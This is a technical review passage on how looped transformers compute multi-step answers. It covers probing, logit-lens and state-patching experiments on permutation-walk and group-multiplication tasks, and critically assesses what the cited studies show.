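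A fixed rate of one hop per iteration appears most clearly where the design enforces it. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) used a one-layer loop for a task about paths in a graph and restricted attention to neighbouring vertices, so information could travel only one edge per iteration. Accuracy jumped from chance once the number of iterations matched the distance. On nested logic and on relations described in text, where attention had no such restriction, accuracy rose gradually. The permutation models in *Inside the Loop* worked hop by hop, but not at a fixed rate.

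## Patching iterations in a model that follows a permutation

The pace of such a walk can be studied more closely in the permutation models of *Inside the Loop*, because the correct node after every hop is known. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues looked for these nodes in the hidden state after every layer, then copied states from one run into another. In most models the nodes appear in the right order, and the answer depends on the states that contain them. But the models mostly failed the strictest test, which was to continue from a copied node along a different map.

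### The task and the notation

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed the task to measure how many steps a model can take without writing any of them down. In the version that Sesodia and colleagues use, a permutation π links 16 nodes in a single cycle. The prompt lists the 16 edges in shuffled order and asks which node lies H hops from a start node s, with H between 1 and 15. The toy walk 3→11→6→2→9 is the case s = 3 and H = 4. The node after h hops is

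z(h) = π^h(s)

and the answer is z(H). The prompt contains every edge, so the model doesn't have to memorise facts as the models of Kohli and colleagues did.

An L × T model runs a block of L layers T times, so the 2 × 16, 4 × 8 and 8 × 4 models all apply 32 layers in total. An ordinary, or untied, model with 32 layers does about as much computation as these three but has 25.7 million parameters, compared with 3.2 million for the 4 × 8 model.

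One iteration of the looped model is

x(t) = f(x(t−1) + τ(t)), for t = 1, …, T

where f is the block and τ(t) is the iteration embedding, a learned vector that differs between iterations. It allows the block to treat the same state differently at iterations 2 and 7, and it can serve as the counter that a loop would otherwise have to keep in its hidden state. The models don't depend on it, though. Three of four 4 × 8 models trained without it still solved the task, and their intermediate nodes still became readable in order.

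The model has no prelude, coda or input injection, so it is a carry loop. Training scored only the output of the last iteration, so nothing directly rewarded the model for reaching a particular node at a particular iteration. The training questions started at one hop and grew to 15 hops over the first 30,000 of 100,000 updates.

### Looped and untied models of equal depth

Sesodia and colleagues trained five models of each design, with different random seeds, and counted a model as successful if it reached 80% accuracy at every number of hops. At a learning rate of 0.001, all five 4 × 8 models succeeded and all five untied 32-layer models failed. At least four of the five models succeeded for both the 8 × 4 and 2 × 16 designs, but no 16 × 2 model did. With 16 layer applications, the best designs succeeded in two of five runs, and with eight or fewer, none succeeded.

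The gap between looped and untied models depends heavily on the learning rate.

| Setting | Looped 4 × 8 | Untied 32-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra training signal at layers 8, 16 and 24 | – | 2 of 5 |
| 32 nodes, learning rate 0.0003: longest chain solved by each model | 6, 0 and 1 hops | 1, 1 and 1 hops |

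At a learning rate of 0.0003, the looped design has one more success and learns somewhat sooner, after an average of 45,000 updates rather than 55,000. So an untied model can represent a solution, and looping mainly makes one easier to find across a range of learning rates.

Even the result at 0.001 may not be due to looping alone. The looped models began training with the output matrices of their attention and feed-forward networks set to zero, while the untied models began with ordinary random values. Kohli and colleagues had found that this choice affects how a looped model behaves after training. Training an untied model from the same zero start would separate the effect of looping from that of initialization.

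The count of five out of five also rests on a lenient test. Each prompt asks five questions about the same cycle, all with the same number of hops, and the count uses the last one, when the prompt already contains the correct answers to the other four. A model that only copied earlier answers would score about 36%. One of the five successful 4 × 8 models answers only 65% of four-hop questions correctly when they come first in the prompt.

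On a cycle of 16 nodes, 15 hops forward lead to the same node as one hop back, so no question needs more than eight steps. The 32-node version removes this shortcut, so 15 hops need 15 steps. Neither design did well on 32 nodes, and the looped design's advantage there comes from one model out of three.

### Reading the nodes in order

For each layer and each hop, Sesodia and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the node z(h) from the hidden state at the last position before the answer. They then subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on shuffled labels:

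selectivity = accuracy with true labels − accuracy with shuffled labels

They called a node decodable once this difference reached 0.5. The table gives the first layer at which each node of a four-hop walk became decodable, in one model of each kind.

| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4 × 8, learning rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, learning rate 0.001 (fails the task) | 27 | never | never | never |
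| Untied, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, extra training signal | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

Each iteration of the looped model has four layers, so the nodes of the walk appear in iterations 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the untied model that solves the task, only the start node appears for 25 layers, and then the whole walk appears in the next five.

On eight-hop questions, the looped models adjusted to the number of iterations they had. Two of the three 2 × 16 models, which had 16 iterations, advanced about one hop per iteration, finished by iteration 12, and made no further hops. The 4 × 8 models also averaged about one hop per iteration, but took roughly two iterations to make the first hop and later made two hops in one iteration. The 8 × 4 models had to make several hops per iteration and reached the answer in the fourth. These results cover only models that answered at least 95%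 of the questions correctly: three 2 × 16 models, three 4 × 8 models and two 8 × 4 models, out of five trained at each size.

The three designs differ in both block size and number of iterations. All three take roughly three or four layers per hop, so a hop might simply require that many layers, wherever the iterations begin and end. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, provide a better comparison because they always used a two-layer block. They trained similar models on ten nodes and decoded the most common answer after each iteration of an eight-hop walk. With eight iterations, the most common pace was one node per iteration, which five of twelve models kept throughout. With six iterations, three of five models moved two nodes at a time. So the pace does depend on the number of iterations, as Zhang and colleagues also found on products of group elements.

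But the number of iterations doesn't fix how far a model moves along the permutation in each one. Two of the models with eight iterations moved two nodes at a time and then kept the answer unchanged, although they had enough iterations to move one node at a time. Several others moved irregularly. Training on final answers alone doesn't determine which of these procedures a model learns.

The task itself also doesn't require a model to walk one hop at a time. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a construction that solves the related p-hop induction task in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 iterations of a single layer, which is five iterations for eight hops. On long walks, the looped models of Sesodia and colleagues could also have reached the answer by a shorter backward route. The researchers tested this in one 2 × 16 model with 12-hop questions, where the answer is four steps back. All twelve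 forward nodes were decodable, with peak selectivity between 0.92 and 0.96, while selectivity for the three intermediate nodes on the backward route never rose above 0.29.

The untied model's first 25 layers are less clear because the probes read only one position. The model could be joining edges into longer jumps at other positions and fetching the results at the end. Late lookup also isn't typical of untied models. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studied ordinary transformers on chains of relations between people and found that changing the first entity mattered most in the first layer, while changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers.

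### The logit lens and a model without readable steps

The logit lens shows the walk much less reliably than the probes do, although it works very well in one 4 × 8 model. If that model's loop stops after iteration t, the output layer predicts the node at hop t, with a probability that rises from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7. The lens assigns a probability of at most 0.10 to nodes the walk has already passed, but a probe can still read each of them for about two more iterations. The state therefore holds a short history of the walk, but the output layer uses only the current node.

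The lens tracked the walk in only one model for each number of iterations. In the others, it showed the answer but none of the nodes before it. For the 4 × 8 and 8 × 4 models in this second group, it showed the answer reliably only after the last iteration. Someone who used only the lens would conclude that most of the models don't follow the walk step by step.

The probes also fail on one 2 × 16 model. It answers 99% of eight-hop questions correctly, but the probes never decode hops 2 to 7. On four-hop questions, the lens splits its probability among hop 2, hop 3 and the answer until iteration 13, when each has about 0.28, and concentrates on the answer only at the end. This model may store the intermediate nodes in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it may follow a different procedure. It differs from the models with readable walks only in its random seed.

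### A donor that shares the map

To test whether the models use the states that the probes read, Sesodia and colleagues patched those states from a donor run into a receiver run. The two runs had the same permutation but different start nodes. After a chosen iteration, they copied the donor's state into the receiver at two positions, the one just before the answer and the one holding the answer's first digit, and let the remaining iterations run. They needed the second position because nodes 10 to 15 have two digits. When they patched only the first position, the answer's first digit changed, but its second digit became the donor's less than a tenth of the time.

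On six-hop questions, two 4 × 8 models always gave the donor's answer when patched after iteration 2 or later. A third model did so only when patched after iteration 6. A fourth gave the donor's answer 97% of the time when patched after iteration 2, and almost always when patched later. The fifth, which answers only 76% of these questions correctly without a patch, gave the donor's answer between 46% and 70% of the time. An untrained model gave neither the donor's answer nor the receiver's.

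This shows that the copied states matter. After iteration 2 of a six-hop walk, the probes can typically decode only the first node, so most of the walk remains. The later iterations complete it from the donor's state, even though the receiver's question is still present at other positions.

This patch is a weak test of the step hypothesis, however, because the copied state also carries the donor's question. In the toy loop, the state copied from the donor with the walk 5→8→1→4→7 contained the current node and the number of hops left. A trained model's state might instead contain only "start at 5 and make four hops", or already contain the answer, 7. The receiver would answer 7 in all three cases, so the patch doesn't show whether the donor was partway through the walk or had yet to work on the question.

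### A donor with a different map

The stricter test gives the donor a different permutation and the same start node. Suppose the receiver's map contains both 3→11→6→2→9 and 1→4→7, while the donor's walk is 3→8→1→12→10. The experimenter copies the donor's state into the receiver after two hops, when the donor has reached node 1. If the receiver uses only the current node, it should continue from 1 along its own map and answer 7. If the copied state contains the finished answer, the receiver should answer 10. If only the question remains, it should start again from 3 and answer 9.

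With δ for the donor's permutation, ρ for the receiver's and a patch after iteration t, the composed answer is

ρ^(H−t)(δ^t(s))

Only one of the five 4 × 8 models gave this answer more often than chance (1 in 16, or about 6%). Its highest rate was 19%, after iteration 5 of a six-hop walk, when one hop remained. It was also the model that had adopted the donor's answer only after iteration 6 in the easier test. No 2 × 16 model exceeded chance.

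So the first patching result doesn't settle whether these models carry a current node that the next iteration can look up on any map. A model that walks hop by hop could still fail this test in several ways. The formula assumes exactly one hop per iteration, but the 4 × 8 models take about two iterations over the first hop and catch up later. A model one hop behind would end at a different node, which would count as a failure. The state could also contain some of the donor's edges, gathered in advance, which the model might keep using.

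Or the state might record where in the prompt the next edge is, instead of which node comes next. The lists are shuffled, so the same place in the receiver's list would usually hold an unrelated edge. In the query experiment, the larger Ouro seemed to rely partly on positions.

Wu, Hu and Zhang largely succeeded in a similar test where positions could not cause this problem, because each node's edge was in the same place in the donor and receiver prompts. They started with models that answer eight-hop questions in six iterations, then trained a small linear transformation to adjust the hidden state so that a seventh iteration would make one more hop. In the donor, the current node was C and the map had C→D. In the receiver, the current node was A and the map had A→B and C→E. They copied only one head's attention pattern, the weights that determine which positions it reads, while the receiver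 kept its own content at those positions. The receiver answered E, the composed result, in 77.8% of cases. When they copied the head's output instead, it answered D, the donor's result, in 80.9%.

A fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B gave similar results on a task in which ten people pass a letter around. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads produced the composed answer in 71.1% of cases, and copying their outputs produced the donor's answer in 93.8%. This is good evidence that a looped model can choose an edge by attention and then read where that edge leads. But the evidence covers only a single hop, and Wu, Hu and Zhang chose the three small models because the walks decoded from them included both one-hop and two-hop moves.

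The added hops became less accurate as more were chained together. In one model, the adjusted state gave the correct next node 99.6% of the time after one extra iteration and 93.6% after two, but only 56.3% after three and about 10% after eight, which is chance on ten nodes. The model seems to have learned an update that works mainly on the states that occurred in training, since a general one-hop rule should have kept working when applied repeatedly.

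*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* repeated the query transfer in the released Ouro-2.6B, using natural questions that need two passages from Wikipedia, and found the same contrast between an easier test and a stricter one. In the easier test, the transfer corrected 33.6% of the errors that the model itself corrects by iteration 3, compared with 19.4% for queries from an unrelated question. In the stricter test, the donor's queries should have led the model to a different intermediate entity. The model followed them in 27.7% of cases, compared with 26.2% for unrelated queries. The transferred queries help somewhat, but the experiment doesn't show that they carry the intermediate entity.

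### Why Huginn showed no such sequence

Lu and colleagues found little sign of step-by-step arithmetic in Huginn, and Sesodia and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference. The first is that Lu and colleagues used only lenses, which can miss a lot, as the permutation models show. This weakens the negative result, but it isn't evidence that Huginn does step-by-step arithmetic. Even a successful probe on Huginn wouldn't settle the question, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* cites work by Shalev Merin in which a probe on Ouro-1.4B could read the intermediate result of a two-step sum, although the model did not use that result.

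The second reason is that the models were trained differently. Geiping and colleagues varied Huginn's number of iterations and shortened its training signal, whereas each permutation model was trained with a fixed number of iterations and could fit its pace to that number. Varying the number of iterations can't be the whole explanation, because the model that Kohli and colleagues trained with two to eight iterations still learned to follow long chains. The shortened training signal is a more plausible obstacle because it caused trouble for Zhou and colleagues, but nobody has trained permutation models both with and without it.

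The third is the data, in which every permutation question has one correct node after each hop, and training covered every number of hops from 1 to 15. Ordinary text rarely has such clearly defined intermediate steps or presents them in such a graded order. Sesodia and colleagues therefore don't claim that the sequence would form under other conditions.

Sesodia and colleagues' explanation leaves out Huginn's input injection, prelude and coda, which the permutation models lack. All their evidence comes from one synthetic task, they probed only four designs, and their largest model, the untied one, has about 26 million parameters. They also didn't test whether a model that makes several hops per iteration could follow a longer walk if it ran for more iterations than in training.

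## Patching and transplanting states in models that multiply group elements

In the permutation models, a single position has to go through the whole walk, at a pace that varies from model to model. Zhang and colleagues chose a task with one intermediate result at each input position, so an experimenter can check each one after every iteration. They trained about 170 small looped transformers on this task and simpler ones. In most of the models that learned it, the correct answers appear from left to right at a steady rate, and patching shows that later answers depend on earlier ones. One model also restores results that the experimenter overwrites, which shows that a loop can work in steps and still recover from a disturbance.

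### Running products in a group

A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each operation has an inverse in the set that undoes it. Multiplying two elements means doing one after the other. For example, the rearrangements of three cards form a group. Let a swap the first two cards and b swap the last two. The order matters here, because starting from ABC, doing a and then b gives BAC and then BCA, whereas doing b and then a gives ACB and then CAB.

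The model receives a sequence of elements g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and must give the running product at every position i:

p(i) = g₁ g₂ … gᵢ

For the sequence a, b, a, b, the four answers are BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. The training loss covers all of them. The experiments use five groups:

| Group | Its elements | Size | Solvable with a fixed number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | flip a bit or leave it alone | 2 | yes |
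| S4 | all rearrangements of four objects | 24 | yes |
| Z60 | move a clock's minute hand by 0 to 59 minutes | 60 | yes |
| A5 | rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps | 60 | probably not |
| S5 | all rearrangements of five objects | 120 | probably not |

Most of the models repeat a block of two layers. They have no positional encoding, the signal that normally marks each token's position in a transformer. Without it, a model needs causal attention to distinguish the order of the elements, meaning that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Position 8 therefore does the same computation in a sequence of 8 elements as in a sequence of 32, which helps explain several of the results.

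### Telling three algorithms apart

A shortcut takes the same number of iterations for any input length. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up the bits so far and the feed-forward network can check whether the total is odd. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that shortcuts also exist for groups such as Z60 and S4. For A5 and S5, no shortcut of reasonable size exists unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and complexity theorists believe they are different.

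A parallel scan combines neighbouring elements first, then the resulting pairs, then groups of four. After iteration l, position i holds the product of the last 2^l elements, so a sequence of 32 takes five iterations and a sequence of 64 takes six. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a looped transformer can solve this kind of problem with a number of iterations proportional to log n. Their construction repeats eight layers and adds nine more after the loop, so it doesn't show that a two-layer block could do the same.

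A serial pass computes each answer from the one before it, p(i) = p(i − 1) gᵢ. It finishes a constant number of positions per iteration, so a sequence twice as long takes twice as many iterations.

Ordinary transformers seem more likely to learn the scan than a step-by-step pass. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned them on products of permutations. They consistently found a scan, which some models combined with a quick test of whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, and they found no evidence of a step-by-step pass.

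To find out what a looped model does, Zhang and colleagues measure when each answer becomes final. Let ŷᵢ(t) be the answer decoded at position i after iteration t, in a sequence of length n that the model solves in T iterations. The convergence time is

τ(n, i) = the smallest k for which ŷᵢ(t) = ŷᵢ(T) at every t from k to T

For the card sequence a, b, a, b, a model with five iterations might give these answers:

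| Iteration | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BAC | ABC | BAC | CAB |
| 2 | BAC | BCA | BAC | ACB |
| 3 | BAC | BCA | CBA | ACB |
| 4 | BAC | BCA | CBA | CAB |
| 5 | BAC | BCA | CBA | CAB |

The convergence times are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Position 4 happens to be correct after iteration 1, but it changes at iteration 2 and only becomes final at iteration 4. At lengths 8, 16 and 32, the longest convergence time would be 8, 16 and 32 for a serial pass that finishes one position per iteration, about 3, 4 and 5 for a scan, and constant for a shortcut.

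As a check, the researchers trained a parity model that received element i only at iteration i, which forced it to work serially. Its longest convergence time grew by exactly one iteration per element. Unlike the skip tests, convergence time covers the iterations before the loop settles. But it depends on what the output layer can decode, so a model might have computed an answer earlier than τ indicates.

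### A solved prefix that grows at constant speed

On S4 and A5, every model that learned the task worked through the sequence in order. The solved prefix, the unbroken run of right answers from the start of the sequence, grew by a nearly constant number of positions, v, at each iteration. Zhang and colleagues call the leading edge of this prefix the computation frontier. The frontier's speed, v, depended on how many iterations the model had in training.

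| Training iterations for length n | Speed needed to finish | Speed v, S4 | Speed v, A5 | Share of a length-64 sequence solved, S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 55% |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 98% |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 19% |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 | 0% |

The A5 models with n/4 iterations fall well short of the speed they need, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of multiplying A5's 60 elements. In every other case, the speed is close to the minimum the model needs to finish in time:

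v ≈ (trained length) / (trained iterations)

Across 23 models, v was nearly proportional to the needed speed, scaling as that speed to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. The last column shows that models with faster frontiers did poorly on sequences longer than the training maximum of 32. At length 64, they solved little of the sequence even with 2.5 times the iterations their schedule allowed.

The training set-up explains half of this rule, the minimum speed of the frontier. If a model always gets n/2 iterations, it must finish a sequence of 8 elements by iteration 4. Position 8 does the same computation in longer sequences, so it must be finished by iteration 4 there too. The frontier must therefore move at least two positions per iteration. This argument also allows a faster frontier, but the models almost never learned one. Models with 2n iterations used two for each position, although models with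 the same block and n iterations used only one. A faster frontier was therefore possible for this block, but it may have been harder to learn when more iterations were available, and the researchers did not search for one.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in models that follow a table of rules. The answer for symbol k first appeared at iteration k in models trained with one iteration per symbol, and at iteration 2k − 1 in models trained with two. On sequences of 32 symbols, the models trained with two got the answer for the last symbol right 100% of the time at iteration 64 but 2.9% of the time at iteration 32.

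One training schedule should have favoured the scan because it allowed ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 iterations. That is 8 for a sequence of 32, and a scan would need only 5. The small models instead learned a frontier that moved about two positions per iteration and left the end of the longest sequences unsolved. Averaged over lengths 1 to 32, the schedule requires a speed of about 2.2 positions per iteration, close to what the models reached. Zhang and colleagues give the average as 4, which is the speed required at length 32 alone. Giving the models learned position labels, which a scan would need to find elements at set distances, didn't change the result.

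The researchers conclude that sharing weights between iterations steers training towards a serial pass, but their own comparison supports this less well than their wording suggests. They built networks with 12 layer applications and varied how many of the layers had separate weights. At the same width, networks with 12 separate layers got 26% of positions right on S4 sequences of length 64, compared with 21% for fully looped ones. When the separate layers were narrowed to match the looped networks' parameter count, their accuracy fell to 15%, below the looped networks' 21%. These accuracy scores don't show which algorithm the networks learned. The claim that ordinary transformers learn a different algorithm rests on other groups' experiments, which used different models and training.

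### Extra iterations for the end of the sequence

If the frontier moves at constant speed, a model with too few iterations should get the last positions in the sequence wrong, and running it for more iterations should correct them. The table gives the percentage of positions answered correctly in sequences of length 32. Every model was trained with about 8 iterations except the S5 model, which was trained with 32.

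| Model | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, two-layer block | 38 | 69 | 95 | 97 | 91 | 85 | 78 |
| S4, four-layer block | 38 | 79 | 96 | 86 | 74 | 69 | 64 |
| Z60 | 53 | 75 | 74 | 74 | 45 | 12 | 5 |
| A5, first trained with n iterations | 35 | 61 | 76 | 76 | 52 | 26 | 13 |
| S5 | 13 | 26 | 38 | 51 | 78 | 99 | – |

The S4 models confirm the prediction. On sequences of unchanged length, running the two-layer model beyond its trained depth raised accuracy from 69% at 8 iterations to 95% at 12 and 97% at 16. The four-layer model rose from 79% to 96% at 12 iterations. This is good evidence that the models had not finished computing their answers after 8 iterations, because extra iterations would not have helped if the answers had already settled. With still more iterations, the same models overthink and lose accuracy, and the Z60 and A5 models lose nearly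 all of theirs.

In the S5 row, accuracy at length 32 is close to what solving one position per iteration would give. After 16 iterations, the model should have solved half of the sequence, and it gets 51% right. At length 64, it falls behind this rate, scoring 64% after 48 iterations instead of the expected 75%.

Zhang and colleagues say that models trained with many iterations stay stable when the loop runs past the trained depth. Their S5 figures can't show this because they stop at that depth. A parity model trained with n iterations stays level, scoring 76% after 32 iterations and 75% after 48, but this is far below the perfect scores the paper reports elsewhere for such models at this length. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, models trained with a fixed depth lost most of their correct answers soon after passing it, which suggests that extra iterations in training aren't enough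 by themselves to keep a model stable.

The constant speed also determines when to stop: a frontier that moves v positions per iteration finishes a sequence of length n after n/v iterations. For an S4 model on sequences of length 48, stopping after n/v iterations, using a v measured on shorter sequences, was nearly as accurate as using the best number of iterations found by trying them all. This works because the number of iterations needed can be calculated from the input's length, which is rarely true of a question put to a language model.

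### Overwriting one position

Patching can test whether each answer is computed from the one before it, which a moving frontier in the decoded answers doesn't prove. If answers are computed this way in a model with v = 1, overwriting position 4 after iteration 4 will make position 5 use the wrong value at iteration 5, and the error will spread to all later answers. Overwriting position 4 after iteration 9 should affect no later answer, because positions 5 to 9 already have their answers and position 10 needs only position 9. The boundary between harmful and harmless changes should therefore move along the sequence at the frontier's speed.

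Zhang and colleagues tested two models by replacing the state at one position after one iteration, letting the loop finish, and recording which answers changed. Positions that the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while positions it had not yet reached inherited the error. In both models, the boundary moved at the model's own v. Zhang and colleagues call the damaged region a cone because it spreads from the patched position. They also stress that no earlier position changed in any of 72 combinations of position and iteration, but none could have, because positions in these models can't attend to later ones.

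Patching the parts of the block separately showed that nearly all the damage to other positions passed through the first layer's attention. The second layer's attention carried less than a tenth as much. Presumably the first layer fetches the previous result, but the experiment does not show which layer multiplies it by the next element.

Showing that a changed state disrupts later answers is weak evidence about what the state contains, because any strange state might disrupt them. Zhou and colleagues ran a more exact test, using pairs of inputs that had the same table of rules and the same symbols from position 9 onward but differed before that. After iteration 8, they copied the donor's state at position 8 into the receiver. In each of ten models, all later answers then matched the donor's continuation in all 237 pairs where the two continuations differed. They read each answer at the iteration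 where it normally first appears, because these models don't keep their answers for long.

This result is stronger than those from the transplants in the permutation models, where the copied state might already have contained the donor's final answer. Position 8 has no access to the symbols after it, so the state copied here could not contain that answer. The receiver must have combined the copied state with its own later symbols, 24 times in a row. Overwriting single positions gave consistent results. In all 320 combinations of model and iteration, replacing position l did the most damage after iteration l.

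Changing weights can't target an iteration in this way, because every iteration uses the same weights. When Zhang and colleagues disturbed the feed-forward weights that seemed most important for a chosen range of iterations, the damage was just as great outside that range.

### Repairing a result or keeping it

After the frontier has passed the overwritten position, a loop that recomputes every answer at each iteration would soon correct the error there, whereas one that computes each answer once and carries it along would keep the error. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of loop. They measured self-damage, the average harm to the answer at the patched position by the end of the run.

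| Model | Self-damage behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| A5, n iterations | 0.02 |
| S4, about log₂ n iterations | 0.95 |
| S4, n/2 iterations | 0.96 |
| S5, n iterations | 0.99 |

The A5 model, the only one found to repair errors, corrects almost all of them, usually within one iteration. The other three keep the error permanently. All four have a moving frontier, so how a model stores its results is separate from how it computes them.

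Transplants gave matching results. The researchers ran two inputs and, after iteration 16, copied the first run's states for the solved part of the sequence into the second run. In the S4 model that keeps errors, 97% to 100% of these positions still gave the first input's answers at the end. In the A5 model, only 2% did, and 99% had returned to the correct answers for the second input.

The A5 model behaves here like the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues, which returned to the solution of their own maze after receiving a state from another one. But we know the A5 model reached its answers one position at a time, so a return to the receiver's own answer after a transplant is not evidence against step-by-step computation. It shows that the model can still recompute the result from its own input. Similarly, a transplant that persists shows only that the model stores what it is given, and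 the frontier needs separate evidence.

The timing of a transplant also matters. In the models that Zhou and colleagues trained to answer at every position, copying a donor's state at position 16 after iteration 16 redirected all later answers in 94% of pairs. With donor and receiver still at matching iterations, the same transplant succeeded in 18% of pairs one iteration later and in none four iterations later.

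They traced this to two separate changes. First, by iteration 20, position 17 no longer responds to a new value at position 16. Inserting the donor's state from iteration 16 and also resetting position 17 to its own earlier state makes position 17 give the donor's answer at the next iteration in 95% of cases, compared with 0% without the reset and 26% with the reset alone. Second, the donor's state itself changes. By iteration 20 it still decodes to the right answer every time, but inserting it with the reset works no better than the reset alone. A failed transplant late in a loop can therefore mean that the next position no longer responds to new values, or that the copied state is no longer in a form that position can use.

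### Moving a trained model to another budget

A5 is hard to learn. Of 22 models trained from scratch with n iterations, identical except for their random seeds, only 8 learned to multiply long sequences, and the rest never got beyond the second position. Zhang and colleagues then continued training successful models with a different number of iterations.

| Group | Change in training iterations | Successful runs | v before | v after |
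|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | from n to about log₂ n | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S4 | from n to about log₂ n | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| S4 | from about log₂ n to n | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The success rate is not very surprising, because each run began with a model that had already learned the task. The changes in speed are more informative. A model that had learned to do one position per iteration switched to two when it had fewer iterations, and a fast model slowed down when it had more. A lack of ability can't easily explain the slowdown, since the model had just been working at twice the speed. So a trained loop's speed is a poor guide to the most it could do in one iteration.

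An alternative is to impose the serial order by releasing element i only at iteration i. This worked for parity but failed on A5 and S5, even with an additional training signal at each iteration for the elements released so far. The researchers conclude that a serial pass is easier for a model to discover than to impose on it. Convincing evidence for A5 would need many runs, because ordinary training has a success rate of only 8 in 22. At that rate, four failures in a row would happen by chance about one time in six.

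### Which measurements predict success on longer sequences

If the frontier is what matters, its properties should predict which models can handle longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of 16 models, with only the random seed varying within a set. They took several measurements on sequences of up to 32 elements, and the table gives each measurement's rank correlation with accuracy on longer sequences. With 16 models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.5 or below about -0.5.

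| Measurement | S4, about log₂ n iterations | A5, n iterations | Parity, n iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the frontier | 0.87 | – | 0.38 |
| Share of a length-32 sequence the frontier completes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of successive hidden states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of successive Jacobians | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |
| Path independence | 0.31 | −0.66 | 0.21 |

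A measurement of the frontier ranked first in every set. But the comparison was easier for these measurements than it looks, because the share of a length-32 sequence that a model completes nearly measures its accuracy at that length, and a model that fails at 32 elements can hardly succeed at 64. This is especially true for A5, where most models either learn the task or fail almost completely.

The high correlation for speed on S4 is partly arithmetic. These models get only nine iterations on 64 elements, so a frontier that moves 2.4 positions per iteration solves about 22, and one that moves 1.9 solves about 17. The faster model scores higher even if both frontiers are equally reliable. The paper also gives the test lengths inconsistently, as 64 and 128 in one place and as 32 and 64 in another. If the second pair is correct, part of the outcome comes from a length that was also used for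 the predictions.

In the A5 set, the similarity measures did correlate with performance. Models whose state changed least between iterations did worst on longer sequences, probably because the models that had failed to learn the task stopped changing early. This would also explain why path independence correlated negatively with performance, although Anil and colleagues had found that it went with better generalisation. Zhang and colleagues argue that similarity measures can separate working models from failed ones but not good models from mediocre ones. The correlation of −0.61 for Jacobians on S4 counts against this, since those models had all learned a frontier to some degree. It is safer to conclude that early convergence can be a bad sign on tasks where the loop has to keep computing until the end of the sequence.

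### Where the rule fails

The link between speed and training iterations doesn't hold for parity. However many iterations the models had in training, their frontier never moved more slowly than 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration. Combining two bits is so easy that attention can apparently handle more than one at a time with no extra computation, and the model then leaves its remaining iterations unused. Parity can also lead to a loop that never settles. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026), a model trained on parity cycles through four states, so its state after any iteration is almost the same as it was four iterations earlier (an average cosine of about 0.95).

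The Z60 models follow the rule when they have many iterations, but with few iterations they stop using a frontier instead of moving it faster. The order of the elements doesn't matter in this group, so a model can add them all at once and take the remainder after dividing by 60. This may be what happens, though the researchers don't establish it. Whatever these models learn is unstable, since their accuracy falls to 5% at 48 iterations.

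With ordinary training, S5 models never developed a frontier, because the group's multiplication table was too large for them to learn. Complexity theory does not explain the failure, since A5, like S5, has no known shortcut, and some models learned A5 completely. To multiply two elements reliably, a small model needed about 500 training steps for S4 and 4,000 for A5, but it had not learned S5's table of 120 × 120 products after 40,000. A wider model learned it in 6,500. When such models trained on pairs for 20,000 steps before seeing longer sequences, all ten learned the task. If a released model shows no step-by-step computation, the reason may therefore only be that it never learned the individual step well enough.

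All of these models have at most about 25 million parameters, and none is a pretrained language model. Zhang and colleagues leave Huginn and Ouro to later work. They also train their models on the correct intermediate result at every position, which ordinary text does not provide. The models of Zhou and colleagues developed a frontier even when the loss covered only the last answer in each sequence, but they were trained on every length from 1 to 32. The computation at a position does not depend on what follows it, so the short sequences taught the models the intermediate answers of the long ones. Neither experiment shows whether a frontier would form in a model trained only on long problems and their final answers.
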